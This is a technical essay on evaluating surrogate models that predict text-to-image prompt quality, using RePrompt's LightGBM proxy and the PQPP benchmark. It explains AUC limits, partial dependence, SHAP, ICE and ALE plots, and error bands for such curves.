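A short calculation shows how much this matters to a proxy. Let σ*ₚ*² be the variance of the prompts' true average scores, and σ*ₑ*² the variance of single images around their prompt's average. If researchers average *k* images per prompt, the noise variance falls to σ*ₑ*²/*k*. The share of the variance in the scores that comes from the prompts is then

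*R* = σ*ₚ*² / (σ*ₚ*² + σ*ₑ*²/*k*)

A surrogate model's inputs include the prompt's features but not the starting noise, so it can't explain more than this share, however good the features are. The table gives the maximum share for two assumed levels of noise.

| Images per prompt | Noise variance equal to prompt variance | Noise variance three times prompt variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
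| 4 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

If the true averages and the noise both follow normal distributions, the highest possible AUC for predicting whether a score is above the mean, as RePrompt's proxy did, is

AUC ceiling = 1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin √(*R*/2)

With one image per prompt, the highest achievable AUC is 0.83 at the lower noise level and 0.73 at the higher one. With four images, these rise to 0.94 and 0.86. The actual proxy for image-emotion alignment had an AUC of 0.60. Noise alone would explain this only if it made up about 95% of the variance in the scores, which seems unlikely, so the features probably also missed something that affects the scores.

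RePrompt generated one image per text, which was a sensible choice for drawing curves because a curve averages over many prompts and most of the noise cancels. With a fixed budget of *N* images and *k* images per text, the variance of such an average is (*k*σ*ₚ*² + σ*ₑ*²)/*N*, where σ*ₚ*² is the variance between texts and σ*ₑ*² is the variance between images of the same text. This is lowest when *k* is 1. If the two variances are equal, generating four images for each of 2,500 texts gives 2.5 times the variance of generating one image for each of 10,000 texts. But with only one image per text, Wang and colleagues could not measure the noise. Three more images for each of 300 texts would have added only 9% to the total and let them estimate roughly how well any proxy could have done.

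## Fitting the proxy and measuring how well it predicts

By this stage RePrompt had 20 features for each of its 10,000 texts. It also had two CLIP scores, one for each kind of alignment, for the image that VQGAN-CLIP made from each text. The texts came from EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of 25,000 conversations that each start from an emotional situation. Wang and colleagues used only each situation's description and emotion label.

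They replaced every score with a label, "high" if it was above the mean and "low" if not, and fitted four types of model to predict the label from the features. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown separately. XGBoost and LightGBM are two implementations of gradient-boosted trees. A multi-layer perceptron is a small neural network.

They compared the four models using five-fold cross-validation, which splits the texts into five groups of 2,000, fits each model to four of the groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each group has served once as the test. Each model is therefore scored only on texts it was not fitted to, so the result measures fidelity. LightGBM did best, with an AUC of 0.60 for image-emotion alignment and 0.73 for image-text alignment.

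### Gradient-boosted trees

A decision tree sorts texts by yes/no questions such as "more than three nouns?" and gives the same output to all texts that end up in the same place. One small tree predicts badly. Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. For a high/low label, the model adds up the outputs of all *M* trees and converts the sum to a probability:

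*F*(*x*) = *t*₁(*x*) + *t*₂(*x*) + … + *t*ₘ(*x*)

P(high) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*F*(*x*)))

Suppose the first tree contributes −0.2 for texts with more than three nouns and the second contributes +0.1 for texts with at least two adjectives. A text with five nouns and two adjectives gets *F* = −0.1, which corresponds to a 47.5% probability of a high score. A real model has dozens or hundreds of trees, and each changes the sum only slightly.

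Trees suit prompt features fairly well because they can handle effects that stop at a threshold, as when a third adjective helps but a tenth makes no difference, and effects that depend on another feature. But nobody can read the rule off a sum of several hundred trees, so RePrompt's proxy itself needed explaining.

### What an AUC of 0.60 means

The image-emotion proxy has an AUC of 0.60, meaning it ranks a random high text above a random low one 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

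If the scores and predictions roughly follow normal distributions, an AUC can be converted into the share of variance that the proxy explains. This is the formula for the AUC ceiling turned round:

*R* = 2 · sin²( (π/2) · (AUC − 1/2) )

| Proxy | AUC | Correlation with the score | Variance explained | Labels it would get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-emotion alignment | 0.60 | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
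| Image-text alignment | 0.73 | 0.50 | 25% | 67% |

Wang and colleagues took their editing rules from the model in the first row because they wanted more expressive pictures. That choice makes sense, since a good model of the wrong score would not have helped them. But this model explains about a twentieth of the variation in the score it was fitted to.

That 5% reflects a real but weak relationship between the features and the score. With 10,000 texts in two groups of similar size, the standard error of an AUC near 0.60 is about 0.006, so the proxy's AUC is many standard errors above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

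The two rows differ only in the text that CLIP compared with the image, because both proxies had the same images, features and choice of model types. So the features can't be useless in general, and something about the emotion score must make it harder to predict from them. One possible reason is that CLIP may be biased towards some emotion words, and none of the 20 features records which emotion a text was about. Fitting a model to the emotion label alone would show how much this matters.

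However, the 0.73 may overstate how well the features explain the generator's behavior under the image-text proxy. The proxy's score depends on the full prompt, so the features may partly predict which texts CLIP tends to score highly with any image. Scoring each text against an image generated from a different, randomly chosen text would test this. If the features also predict these mismatched scores, part of the 0.73 reflects CLIP's treatment of the text rather than the generator.

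### What the split at the mean throws away

Wang and colleagues split the scores because they found explanations of a classifier more intuitive than those of a regression model. A 60% chance of an above-average image is easier to grasp than a predicted cosine of 0.214.

If the scores follow a normal distribution and the effects are small, splitting the scores at their mean loases as much precision as discarding 36% of the texts (the remaining share is 2/π). In that case, RePrompt's 10,000 texts gave about as much precision as 6,400 texts with unsplit scores.

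Splitting scores into low and high at the mean also limits the proxy to predicting whether an image scores above the mean. If the mean is 0.21, a feature that raises an image's score from 0.205 to 0.215 counts in full because it moves the image from low to high. A feature that raises the score from 0.22 to 0.30 doesn't count, even though it makes the picture far better, and neither does one that improves a terrible image to a poor one. The proxy can therefore identify features that push images past the mean, but someone who wants the best possible picture, or wants to avoid the worst, needs a different model.

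Finally, scores near the mean get nearly arbitrary labels, because each text had only one image. If the starting noise adds as much variance as the prompts do, about a quarter of the labels differ from those based on the texts' true averages. If it adds three times as much, a third do. A regression on the raw scores would have avoided the first two problems, and the researchers could still have converted its predictions into chances of an above-average image.

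### The PQPP benchmark

RePrompt's figures cover one generator and one automatic score. PQPP, a benchmark by Poesina and colleagues, is a broader test of how well one can predict how successful people will judge a prompt to be.

Poesina and colleagues' 10,200 prompts consist of 200 from DrawBench, a set written to test image generators, and 10,000 captions from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. To get a varied set, they grouped the captions into 10,000 clusters by meaning and took the most central caption from each. They generated two images per prompt with each of two diffusion models, GLIDE and the newer Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), for a total of 40,800 images.

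Annotators gave an image 2 points if it showed more than half of the concepts in the prompt, 1 if it showed fewer, 0 if it was unrelated, and −1 if it had visible faults. The researchers kept three ratings for each image, decided by majority whether it was relevant at all, and averaged the votes on the winning side. For example, votes of 2, 1 and −1 give 1.5, because the −1 is dropped. A prompt's score for a generator is the average over its two images. The researchers mixed in the original photographs and rejected annotators who failed to rate nearly all of these as highly relevant or who agreed too little with a control group, which left 147 of the 173 annotators.

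They fitted predictors to 6,080 prompts and tested them on 2,080 others. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the human scores, with its square in brackets to show the share of variance explained.

| Predictor | GLIDE | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | −0.09 (0.8%) | −0.11 (1.1%) |
| BERT, text only | 0.57 (32%) | 0.28 (8%) |
| BERT, fitted to the other generator | 0.17 (2.7%) | 0.15 (2.3%) |
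| CLIP, text and images | 0.65 (42%) | 0.38 (14%) |
| CLIP, fitted to the other generator | 0.26 (7%) | 0.18 (3%) |

Poesina and colleagues tested 15 simple features, including word count, average word length, the share of numerals and prepositions, and several measures of how a prompt's words relate to similar words. None explained as much as 2% of the variance for either generator. RePrompt's 5% therefore doesn't seem unusually low, although these tests took one feature at a time and left out RePrompt's counts of nouns, verbs and adjectives, so a proxy that combined 20 features could do better.

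BERT's share drops sharply across generators, from 32% to 2.7% on GLIDE and from 8% to 2.3% on SDXL. Even these small shares overstate how well it predicts, because correlation ignores errors in the overall level and spread of the predictions. For example, adding half a point to every prediction would not change the correlation.

Proxies also predict less well on a different kind of prompt. For GLIDE, a BERT model fitted to MS COCO captions had a correlation of 0.55 on other captions but 0.24 on DrawBench, so the share of variance explained fell from 30% to 6%. A fidelity figure therefore applies only to a particular generator, score and kind of prompt. RePrompt's AUC of 0.60 applies to everyday accounts of emotional situations and is weak evidence of how well a proxy would predict for prompts that an illustrator might write.

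### Why fidelity is low, and how to find out

The proxy's average squared error on new prompts splits into three parts. Let *μ* be a prompt's own average score over many images, and let *m*(*x*) be the average score of all prompts that have feature values *x*. Then

E[(*y* − *g*)²] = E[(*y* − *μ*)²] + E[(*μ* − *m*)²] + E[(*m* − *g*)²]

The first part is the noise in single images and ratings. The second is the variation between prompts with identical feature values, so it measures how inadequate the features are. The third is the gap between the proxy's predictions and the best possible predictions from those features, so it measures how weak the proxy is. A researcher can estimate the three parts separately, and each needs a different remedy.

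Comparing several images of the same prompt would measure the noise in the score, but RePrompt had only one image per text. The two noise levels assumed earlier still give a range for how much the proxy misses. The proxy explains 5% of the variance in the score. If noise makes up half of the variance, the remaining 45% comes from properties of the prompts that the proxy misses. If noise makes up three quarters, those properties account for 20%, which is still four times as much as the proxy explains.

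Noise in the image scores harms the test of a proxy more than the fit. In *Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) predict from the prompt how well several generators and settings would do, then send the prompt to the one with the best balance of quality and compute. They fitted their predictor 100 times with one image per prompt and 100 times with three. With the compute of a 22-step SDXL run, the chosen images had an average CLIP score of 0.2828 with one image and 0.2832 with three, while always using SDXL gave 0.2805. Single images were enough for most of the gain because a model fitted to thousands of prompts averages out much of the noise in their scores. The test scores get no such averaging, so noise in them makes a sound proxy look worse than it is.

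One can test whether the features are poor by fitting a model with richer inputs to the same prompts and scores. PQPP comes close to this test by comparing the word count with BERT, which receives the whole text. For GLIDE, the share of variation explained rises from about 1% to 32%, so the simple features missed much of what could be predicted from the prompt. For SDXL it rises only to 8%, perhaps partly because most images in the benchmark got the top rating and a stronger generator leaves less variation to explain. Wang and colleagues could have run the same test by fitting a text model to their 10,000 texts and scores.

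If the richer model predicts better, the next step is to find which readable feature the proxy lacks, and the proxy's worst errors are a good place to look. In PQPP, the generators did well with objects, even those described in detail, but had trouble with people in a specific pose using something like a tennis racket or a baseball bat. Whether the prompt describes a person handling an object is an easily understood feature that word counts don't capture.

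A designed set of prompts gives cleaner evidence. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque varied the number of objects separately from the kinds of requirement. Errors in written text rose by 243% between their easy and hard prompts, more than errors in any other skill. A proxy for prompts like these needs a feature for written text, and perhaps a separate outcome score for it.

To check for a weak model, one keeps the features and scores fixed and changes the model or the amount of data. RePrompt passes this check reasonably well. Adding more texts had stopped helping, and Wang and colleagues had already tried four types of model, so a fifth would probably not have helped much either. But they report AUCs only for LightGBM, so it is unclear how close the others came.

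The proxy's design can affect how well it predicts. Li and colleagues generally got better results from a transformer than from averaging the scores of the most similar training prompts, although both used CLIP's text vectors. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* compares three predictors that started from the same prompts and initial noise for the generator DreamShaper. Their predictions of one preference score had rank correlations of 0.16, 0.68 and 0.73 with the true values. The worst predictor received only a few summary statistics of the generator's internal attention (how strongly each part of the image draws on each word), so its design had also discarded useful input.

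The features and the score are therefore more likely to be the problem for RePrompt. Better versions of both can make a large difference. Kim and colleagues used the text encoder's vectors as features, averaged scores over 20 images per prompt, and reached a rank correlation of about 0.7, which amounts to roughly half of the variance. They point out that their target is a learned score, not human judgement.

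That caveat is serious because a predictor can match an automatic score well but human ratings poorly. In PQPP, when Poesina and colleagues replaced the human ratings with an automatic preference score, HPSv2, the correlation of their CLIP predictor rose from 0.38 to 0.73 for SDXL but fell from 0.65 to 0.26 for GLIDE.

The choice of measure can also mislead, so a fidelity figure should be reported with a baseline, such as the error from always guessing the mean. Kim and colleagues also report that their predictions were off by less than 4% on average. But the prompts' average scores all lie between about 17 and 27 and cluster near 22, so guessing the overall mean every time would be off by only about 5%.

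### Whether a weak predictor can reveal a real effect

RePrompt's method depends on whether a proxy that explains 5% of the variance can reveal anything true about nouns or adjectives. If it can't, its partial dependence curves are worthless.

A proxy that predicts individual images poorly can arguably still estimate a feature's average effect well, because estimating an average is much easier than predicting one image. Suppose half of the prompts have a feature that raises the score by 0.4 standard deviations. A proxy that captured this feature perfectly and nothing else would explain 4% of the variance and have an AUC of about 0.58, slightly worse than RePrompt's. Yet with 10,000 prompts, the standard error of the effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, so the estimate would be accurate to within about a tenth of its size. An image from a prompt with the feature would score higher than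 one from a prompt without it about 61% of the time, which is useful to someone who makes hundreds of images even though it is a poor guide to any single one.

Li and colleagues' results fit this argument. On prompts written by real users, the best single generator averaged 1.03 on the preference score ImageReward. Sending each prompt to the generator with the highest predicted quality raised the average to 1.09, and picking the best generator for each prompt with hindsight would have raised it to 1.45. The predictor achieved only about a seventh of the possible gain, but that gain held up on nearly 10,000 new prompts.

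However, their data had an advantage over RePrompt's because every prompt went to every generator, so the generators could be compared on the same prompts. RePrompt compared different texts, and a low-fidelity proxy by definition misses most of what makes those texts differ.

Suppose that descriptions of parties score one standard deviation lower than other texts, and that they make up 30% of the texts with many nouns but 10% of the rest. Texts with many nouns will then score 0.2 standard deviations lower on average, even if nouns have no effect. If half of the texts have many nouns, that difference explains about 1% of the variance. All 20 of RePrompt's features together explain about 5%, so a modest imbalance in topic could produce a feature's entire partial dependence curve. Deleting nouns from a description of a party still wouldn't raise its score, because the topic would stay the same.

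High fidelity wouldn't be enough either. The best DreamShaper predictor, which had a rank correlation of 0.73, was used to choose the most promising of 100 starting noises for each prompt. This raised the average preference score only from 0.3461 to 0.3464, probably because the predictor was good at telling easy prompts from hard ones, which doesn't help when the prompt stays the same and only the noise changes. Editing a prompt raises the same difficulty, because a correlation across texts doesn't measure how well the predictor captures the effect of changing one text.

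The cause of the low fidelity matters more than the AUC. Noise unrelated to the features flattens a curve but doesn't reverse it, and using more texts makes the curve steadier. A weak model can smooth away a threshold or misplace it, and comparing it with another type of model would often reveal the error. Wang and colleagues had four model types and five folds, so they could have drawn each curve 20 times to check whether it kept its shape, but they report no such comparison. Poor features are the most dangerous cause, because a missing property that tends to occur in texts with many nouns can reverse the curve for nouns. All 20 curves would then show the same reversal, and a sample of 100,000 texts would produce the same wrong curve with a smaller margin of error.

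## Computing and reading partial dependence plots

Wang and colleagues derived their advice about nouns, verbs and adjectives from partial dependence curves. Friedman (2001) proposed these plots in *Greedy function approximation* to interpret sums of decision trees, the same kind of model as RePrompt's LightGBM proxy. The plots work for any model that takes features and returns a number, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) still lists them among the most popular explanation techniques.

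### The average behind a curve

Let *s* be the value given to the feature under study, and let *C* stand for all the other features. The partial dependence of the proxy *g* at *s* is

PD(*s*) = E_C[ *g*(*s*, *C*) ]

The average runs over the other features as they occur across all prompts, including prompts whose own value of the studied feature is far from *s*. With *n* prompts, the estimate is

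PD(*s*) ≈ (1/*n*) · Σᵢ *g*(*s*, *cᵢ*)

where *cᵢ* holds the other features of prompt *i*. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for the insurance industry, sets out the algorithm:

1. Copy the table of prompts and overwrite the studied feature with *s* in every row.
2. Run the model on every row of the copy.
3. Average the predictions. This gives one point of the curve.
4. Repeat for the next value and plot the points.

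*Partial dependence plots*, a page in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, describes a shortcut for tree models that goes through each tree once per value of *s*. At a split on the studied feature, the algorithm follows the branch that fits *s*. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way.

A proxy with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Let

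*g* = 0.5 + 0.1 · [adjectives ≥ 2] − 0.1 · [nouns ≥ 4] − 0.1 · [both]

where a bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The prediction is the probability that the image scores above the mean. Two adjectives help a prompt with few nouns, but the last term cancels the benefit if there are four nouns or more. The table applies this proxy to four prompts, first as they are and then with the number of adjectives overwritten.

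| Prompt | Nouns | Adjectives | Prediction | With 0 adjectives | With 2 adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | | | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The curve for adjectives is 0.45 for zero or one adjective and 0.50 for two or more. The curve for nouns, computed the same way, is 0.55 for up to three nouns and 0.40 for four or more. Both curves are correct averages, but the 0.05 rise for adjectives combines a rise of 0.1 for prompts A and B with no change for C and D, so it doesn't match the effect for any of the four prompts.

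### Ranking the features with SHAP

RePrompt's proxy had 20 features, so Wang and colleagues first ranked them with SHAP to decide which curves to examine. SHAP starts from the mean prediction and fixes the features at a prompt's values one at a time. At each step, it fills in the remaining features with values from the other prompts and averages the resulting predictions. A feature's SHAP value is the change in that average when the feature is fixed, averaged over every order in which the features could be fixed.

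For prompt B, revealing the two adjectives first raises the average by 0.025, from the starting point of 0.475 to 0.50. Revealing them after the three nouns raises the average by 0.05, from 0.55 to 0.60. The SHAP value for B's adjectives is the mean of these two changes, 0.0375.

| Prompt | Prediction | SHAP value of nouns | SHAP value of adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.0625 | −0.0375 |
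| B | 0.6 | +0.0875 | +0.0375 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.0625 | −0.0125 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.0875 | +0.0125 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | | 0.075 | 0.025 |

In each row, the two values add up to the difference between the prediction and 0.475. The averages in the last row give the global ranking, in which nouns are three times as important as adjectives. Removing D's adjectives would not change the prediction, but they still get a small positive value because they raise the average prediction when the number of nouns is unknown. A SHAP value is therefore a poor guide to the effect of editing a prompt, even the prompt it describes.

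RePrompt's ranking helped Wang and colleagues choose the six features behind their editing rules. Adjectives mattered about as much as nouns and verbs in that ranking. Wang and colleagues contrast this with O'Connor and Andreas's finding that language models lose more information without nouns and verbs than without adjectives.

The exact order of such a ranking is not very reliable when features are correlated, as word counts usually are in texts of different lengths. Some importance measures replace a feature's value with one from any case, while others use only values that fit the case's other features. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), the two approaches often give drastically different results for highly correlated features, and both have serious shortcomings. The table above uses the first approach.

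### From a curve to a recommended range

For each of the six features, Wang and colleagues selected the values at which the curve lies above the proxy's mean prediction:

{ *s* : PD(*s*) > E[*g*] }

| Part of speech | Recommended number | Recommended mean concreteness (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | Fewer than 4 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| Adjectives | More than 1 | Above 2.0 |
| Verbs | Fewer than 3 | Above 2.0 |

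The rubric was based on these ranges. The two-feature proxy gives the same ranges for the numbers of nouns and adjectives, since 0.50 and 0.55 are above its mean of 0.475, and 0.45 and 0.40 are below it.

The range for noun concreteness has an upper limit, even though the interview participants advised being concrete. "A wet acrobat drops an orange accordion" falls within every range except this one, because its nouns have a mean concreteness of 4.66. The limit could mean that the proxy predicts less emotion for pictures full of solid objects, or it may reflect what people write about when they use words like "accordion".

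If a value is in the recommended range, the proxy's average prediction with the feature set to that value is better than its average prediction for the unmodified texts. The range doesn't show how much better, since it would look the same whether the curve exceeded the mean by 0.001 or by 0.1. It also doesn't identify the best value. A text with three nouns satisfies the rule even if the curve is much higher at one noun.

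More seriously, the procedure finds a recommended range for almost any feature. If the features are independent, the curve's average over the texts equals the mean prediction, so any curve that isn't flat must be above the mean somewhere. If Wang and colleagues had added the number of letters "e" in the text as a feature, the trees would have picked up some chance pattern, and the procedure would have returned a range for that number. Ranking the features first removes the least useful ones, but it doesn't set a minimum effect size. When features are correlated, the mean isn't a reliable reference point, because predictions for unrealistic combinations of feature values can push a whole curve above or below it.

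Reporting how much the prediction changes with a proposed edit, such as between one adjective and two, would be more informative. In the small example, the difference is 0.05, or five more above-average images per hundred prompts if the proxy is right. A user could then judge whether the edit is worth making.

### Averages that hide interactions

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as adjectives and nouns do in the small proxy. The rule "use at least two adjectives" alone leaves the prediction for prompt C at 0.4. If the user also cuts C's nouns from five to three, the prediction rises to 0.5 because of the cut and then to 0.6 because of the adjectives. RePrompt applies all its rules to a text, so it would suit a proxy with this interaction, but it would suit a proxy less well if, for example, adding adjectives helped only texts with many nouns.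 The six separate curves can't show which kind of interaction a proxy has.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, show how averaging can hide a strong effect. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose by 5 for each unit of one feature if a second feature was positive, and fell by 5 if it was negative. When they fitted gradient-boosted trees to these data, the partial dependence curve for the first feature was almost flat, although that feature affected the outcome in every case.

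Goldstein and colleagues' remedy is to plot a separate curve for every case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. It shows how the prediction for one prompt changes as the studied feature varies and the prompt's other features stay the same. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves, so plotting them requires no extra predictions. For adjectives in the small example, the curves for A and B rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and those for C and D stay at 0.4. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, one group of curves rises and another falls.

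If a feature doesn't interact with any other, all its individual curves have the same shape and differ only in height. The average alone can't show whether this is true. Differences in shape are hard to see when the curves start at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues also subtract each curve's starting value to make them all start at zero. Colouring the curves by a second feature can then show where an interaction comes from. In data on Boston house prices, they found that the predicted price rose with the age of the homes in areas with large homes and fell in areas with small ones. For RePrompt's proxy, one could plot a few hundred curves for the number of adjectives and colour them by the number of nouns.

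A two-feature plot shows the interaction more directly by setting both features at once. For the small proxy it has only four cells:

| | Fewer than 2 adjectives | 2 or more adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 nouns | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 or more nouns | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An example in scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence Plots* shows the same pattern in housing data. The predicted price depends strongly on house age where there are fewer than two occupants per household, but hardly at all where there are more. Checking every pair of features is practical for RePrompt's six, which form 15 pairs, but all 20 features form 190, which is too many to read by eye.

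Neither plot can show an interaction with a variable that isn't an input to the proxy. For example, adjectives may well help sad texts more than joyful ones, but none of RePrompt's features records the emotion. Two texts with the same 20 feature values have identical individual curves, even if one is about a funeral and the other about a wedding. Testing for this interaction would require adding the emotion as a feature or fitting separate proxies for pleasant and unpleasant emotions. This would be worth doing because the CLIP score tracked people's judgements much better for sadness than for joy.

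### Feature values that no prompt has

Overwriting one feature without changing the others can produce rows that don't correspond to any possible prompt. *ggRandomForests* (2016), which describes a package for plotting random forests, gives the example of a medical model that includes height, weight and body mass index. The algorithm changes the index but not the height or weight that determine it, so it averages predictions for people who can't exist.

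RePrompt's features have the same problem. Computing the curve for the number of adjectives changes each text's adjective count but leaves its mean adjective concreteness unchanged. When the count is set to zero, the acrobat prompt has no adjectives but still has a mean adjective concreteness of 4.56. When the count is set to two, "I miss her" has two adjectives but no concreteness value for them.

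This can change the curve. Suppose texts without adjectives tend to score low, and the trees have learned this from the missing concreteness value instead of the zero count. Overwriting the count with zero leaves the concreteness value in place, so the prediction doesn't fall. The curve would be flat between zero and one adjective even though texts without adjectives tend to score lower. The trees' choice of column could be a matter of chance, because both columns contain the same information.

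Other combinations are possible but so rare that the proxy has learned nothing about them. Longer texts have more nouns, verbs and adjectives. If the algorithm sets the number of nouns in "I miss her" to nine, the result describes a text with nine nouns, one verb and no adjectives. A tree still returns a value, but that value comes from the training texts that ended up in the same leaf, which may be quite different.

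*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016; journal version by Apley and Zhu, 2020) shows how badly this can distort partial dependence curves. Apley simulated 200 cases with two nearly equal features and an outcome equal to the first feature plus the square of the second. A regression tree fitted the data well, but its partial dependence curves were far off. For example, at low values of the first feature, the average included combinations with high values of the second, where there were no data and the tree's predictions were much too high.

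Apley repeated the exercise 50 times with small neural networks and some noise in the outcome. The networks explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation, close to the maximum possible, but many of their partial dependence curves were still useless. High fidelity on real prompts doesn't guarantee reliable curves, because the usual test of fidelity contains no impossible prompts. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou likewise find in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) that methods of this kind put significant weight on predictions for impossible inputs.

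One alternative is to average only over prompts that have the feature value being plotted. This avoids unrealistic combinations but mixes up the effects of correlated features. If prompts with many nouns also have many verbs, and verbs lower the score, the curve for nouns will fall even if the surrogate doesn't use the noun count.

Apley's solution is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, which changes each prompt only slightly. For word counts, the calculation can go one word at a time:

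step(*k*) = average of *g*(*k*, *cᵢ*) − *g*(*k* − 1, *cᵢ*) over the prompts that have *k* nouns

ALE(*k*) = step(1) + step(2) + … + step(*k*) − constant

For each text with four nouns, the surrogate model makes one prediction with the noun count set to four and another with it set to three. The average difference is the step from three nouns to four. Because each text is compared with itself, the effects of its verbs and adjectives mostly cancel. The constant shifts the curve so that it averages zero over the data. For a continuous feature such as mean concreteness, one divides the range into intervals with similar numbers of texts and compares the predictions for each text at the two ends of its interval. In Apley's simulations, these curves came close to the true effects every time.

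ALE plots also take less computation, as they need only two predictions per prompt however many points the curve has. For 10,000 prompts, that is 20,000 predictions, compared with 200,000 for a 20-point partial dependence curve, although the difference hardly matters when the predictions come from a surrogate model.

Each step of an ALE curve uses different texts. In the small example, B is the only prompt with exactly two adjectives, so the step from one to two is 0.1. The partial dependence curve rises by 0.05 because it also includes C and D. With thousands of texts, the right-hand steps of a noun curve come only from long texts, so the whole curve doesn't show what would happen to a short text as nouns were added. Apley also warns against interpreting either type of single-feature curve on its own when features interact strongly.

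ALE plots don't fully solve the problem for prompts either. The step from zero adjectives to one takes texts with one adjective and sets the count to zero, but the mean concreteness still includes the missing adjective. A better remedy is to add an adjective to each text itself, recompute all 20 features and rerun the proxy, so that the count and the mean concreteness change together. This takes little computing because the proxy is fast, but the result depends on which adjectives are added, so one should draw them from a realistic list and average over several.

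A plot should at least show where the data are. The curves in scikit-learn's example have tick marks on the axis for each tenth of the data, so readers can tell which parts of a curve are based on few cases.

### How certain a curve is

Wang and colleagues report no error bands for their curves. The simplest band would treat the proxy as fixed and measure only the error from averaging over a limited number of texts. If the individual predictions at a point on the curve have a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over 10,000 texts gives a standard error of 0.001, and the band would be almost invisible. It would also be misleading, because a different set of 10,000 texts would produce a different proxy.

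Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process*, explain how to account for the error that comes from the choice of training data. One draws a new training set from the existing texts with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them, then refits the model and computes the curve on the texts left out. They recommend about 15 repetitions. The average of the curves is the estimate, and their spread shows how much the estimate depends on the training data.

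The 15 training sets overlap, so their curves are more alike than curves from 15 truly separate datasets would be. Molnar and colleagues therefore use a corrected variance:

Var(*s*) = (1/*m* + *n*₂/*n*₁) · *v*(*s*)

Here *m* is the number of refits, *v*(*s*) is the variance of the refitted curves at *s*, and *n*₂/*n*₁ is the ratio of left-out cases to training cases, about 0.58 for this procedure. With 15 refits, the correction makes the bands about three times as wide. In simulations, 95% bands without the correction contained their target curve only 38% to 59% of the time, depending on the model and the data. With the correction, they contained it 86% to 98% of the time.

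An example with real data shows how refitting can change an interpretation. A random forest fitted to data from 918 patients showed a bump in the predicted risk of heart disease at around age 50. Averaging over 15 refits smoothed the bump, so part of it came from the particular fit. The importance ranking also changed below the top two features, which were the only ones whose intervals excluded zero. A similar check on RePrompt's ranking would show whether all six chosen features belong near the top.

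For RePrompt's ranges, the uncertainty that matters is in the difference between the curve and the mean prediction. An analyst can compute this difference in every refit and accept a range only if the band for the difference stays above zero. The refits also show how stable the cut-offs are. If the curve for nouns crosses the mean at three nouns in some refits and at six in others, "fewer than four" is too precise.

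A partial dependence curve can be averaged over the texts used to train the proxy or over new ones. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) finds that new data are preferable in theory, but that the bias from using training data is negligible in practice and matters less than having more cases. Using all 10,000 texts to draw a curve is therefore reasonable.

### When a curve reflects the data

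Error bands show how much a curve would vary between refits, but every refit could be wrong in the same way. Molnar and colleagues define the correct curve as the partial dependence of the true average outcome for each combination of features, E[*y* | *x*], instead of the fitted model. They prove that if a type of model is unbiased, meaning that its predictions would be right on average over many training sets, its partial dependence curves are unbiased too.

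A low AUC doesn't violate this condition, because noise in the scores lowers the AUC without making the predictions wrong on average. But RePrompt's proxy is probably biased, because boosted trees usually have settings that limit how closely they fit the data. These settings improve prediction but pull estimated effects towards zero, so the curves may be too flat. Molnar and colleagues point out that this bias is hard to test for and that their bands don't account for it.

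Some points on a partial dependence curve also have no correct value. A text with no adjectives can't have an adjective concreteness of 4.56, so there is no true average score to compare with the curve at zero adjectives.

Where the correct curve exists, it describes the whole process that produced the scores, including the choice of texts, VQGAN-CLIP, the starting noise and the CLIP score. For RePrompt, it would compare different texts by their number of nouns, showing how often their images score above the mean after balancing the other 19 features.

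### When a curve shows the effect of an edit

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the formula for partial dependence is the same as the back-door adjustment of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. That formula estimates the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened:

E[ *Y* | do(*S* = *s*) ] = E_C[ E[ *Y* | *S* = *s*, *C* ] ]

The expression do(*S* = *s*) means that someone sets the feature *S* to *s*, rather than finding prompts in which it already has that value. If the proxy estimates the inner average on the right-hand side well, the whole right-hand side is the proxy's partial dependence.

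In a later talk, *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, Zhao (2024) separates explaining a machine from explaining the real world. The surrogate is a machine that takes the features as inputs, so overwriting a feature's column is a real intervention on the surrogate, and the partial dependence curve correctly describes how its average prediction responds. But people who edit prompts want to know how the generator's images respond, and the curve shows this only if further conditions hold.

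Zhao and Hastie require a model that predicts well, so that it closely approximates the process it represents. RePrompt's proxy is a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.60.

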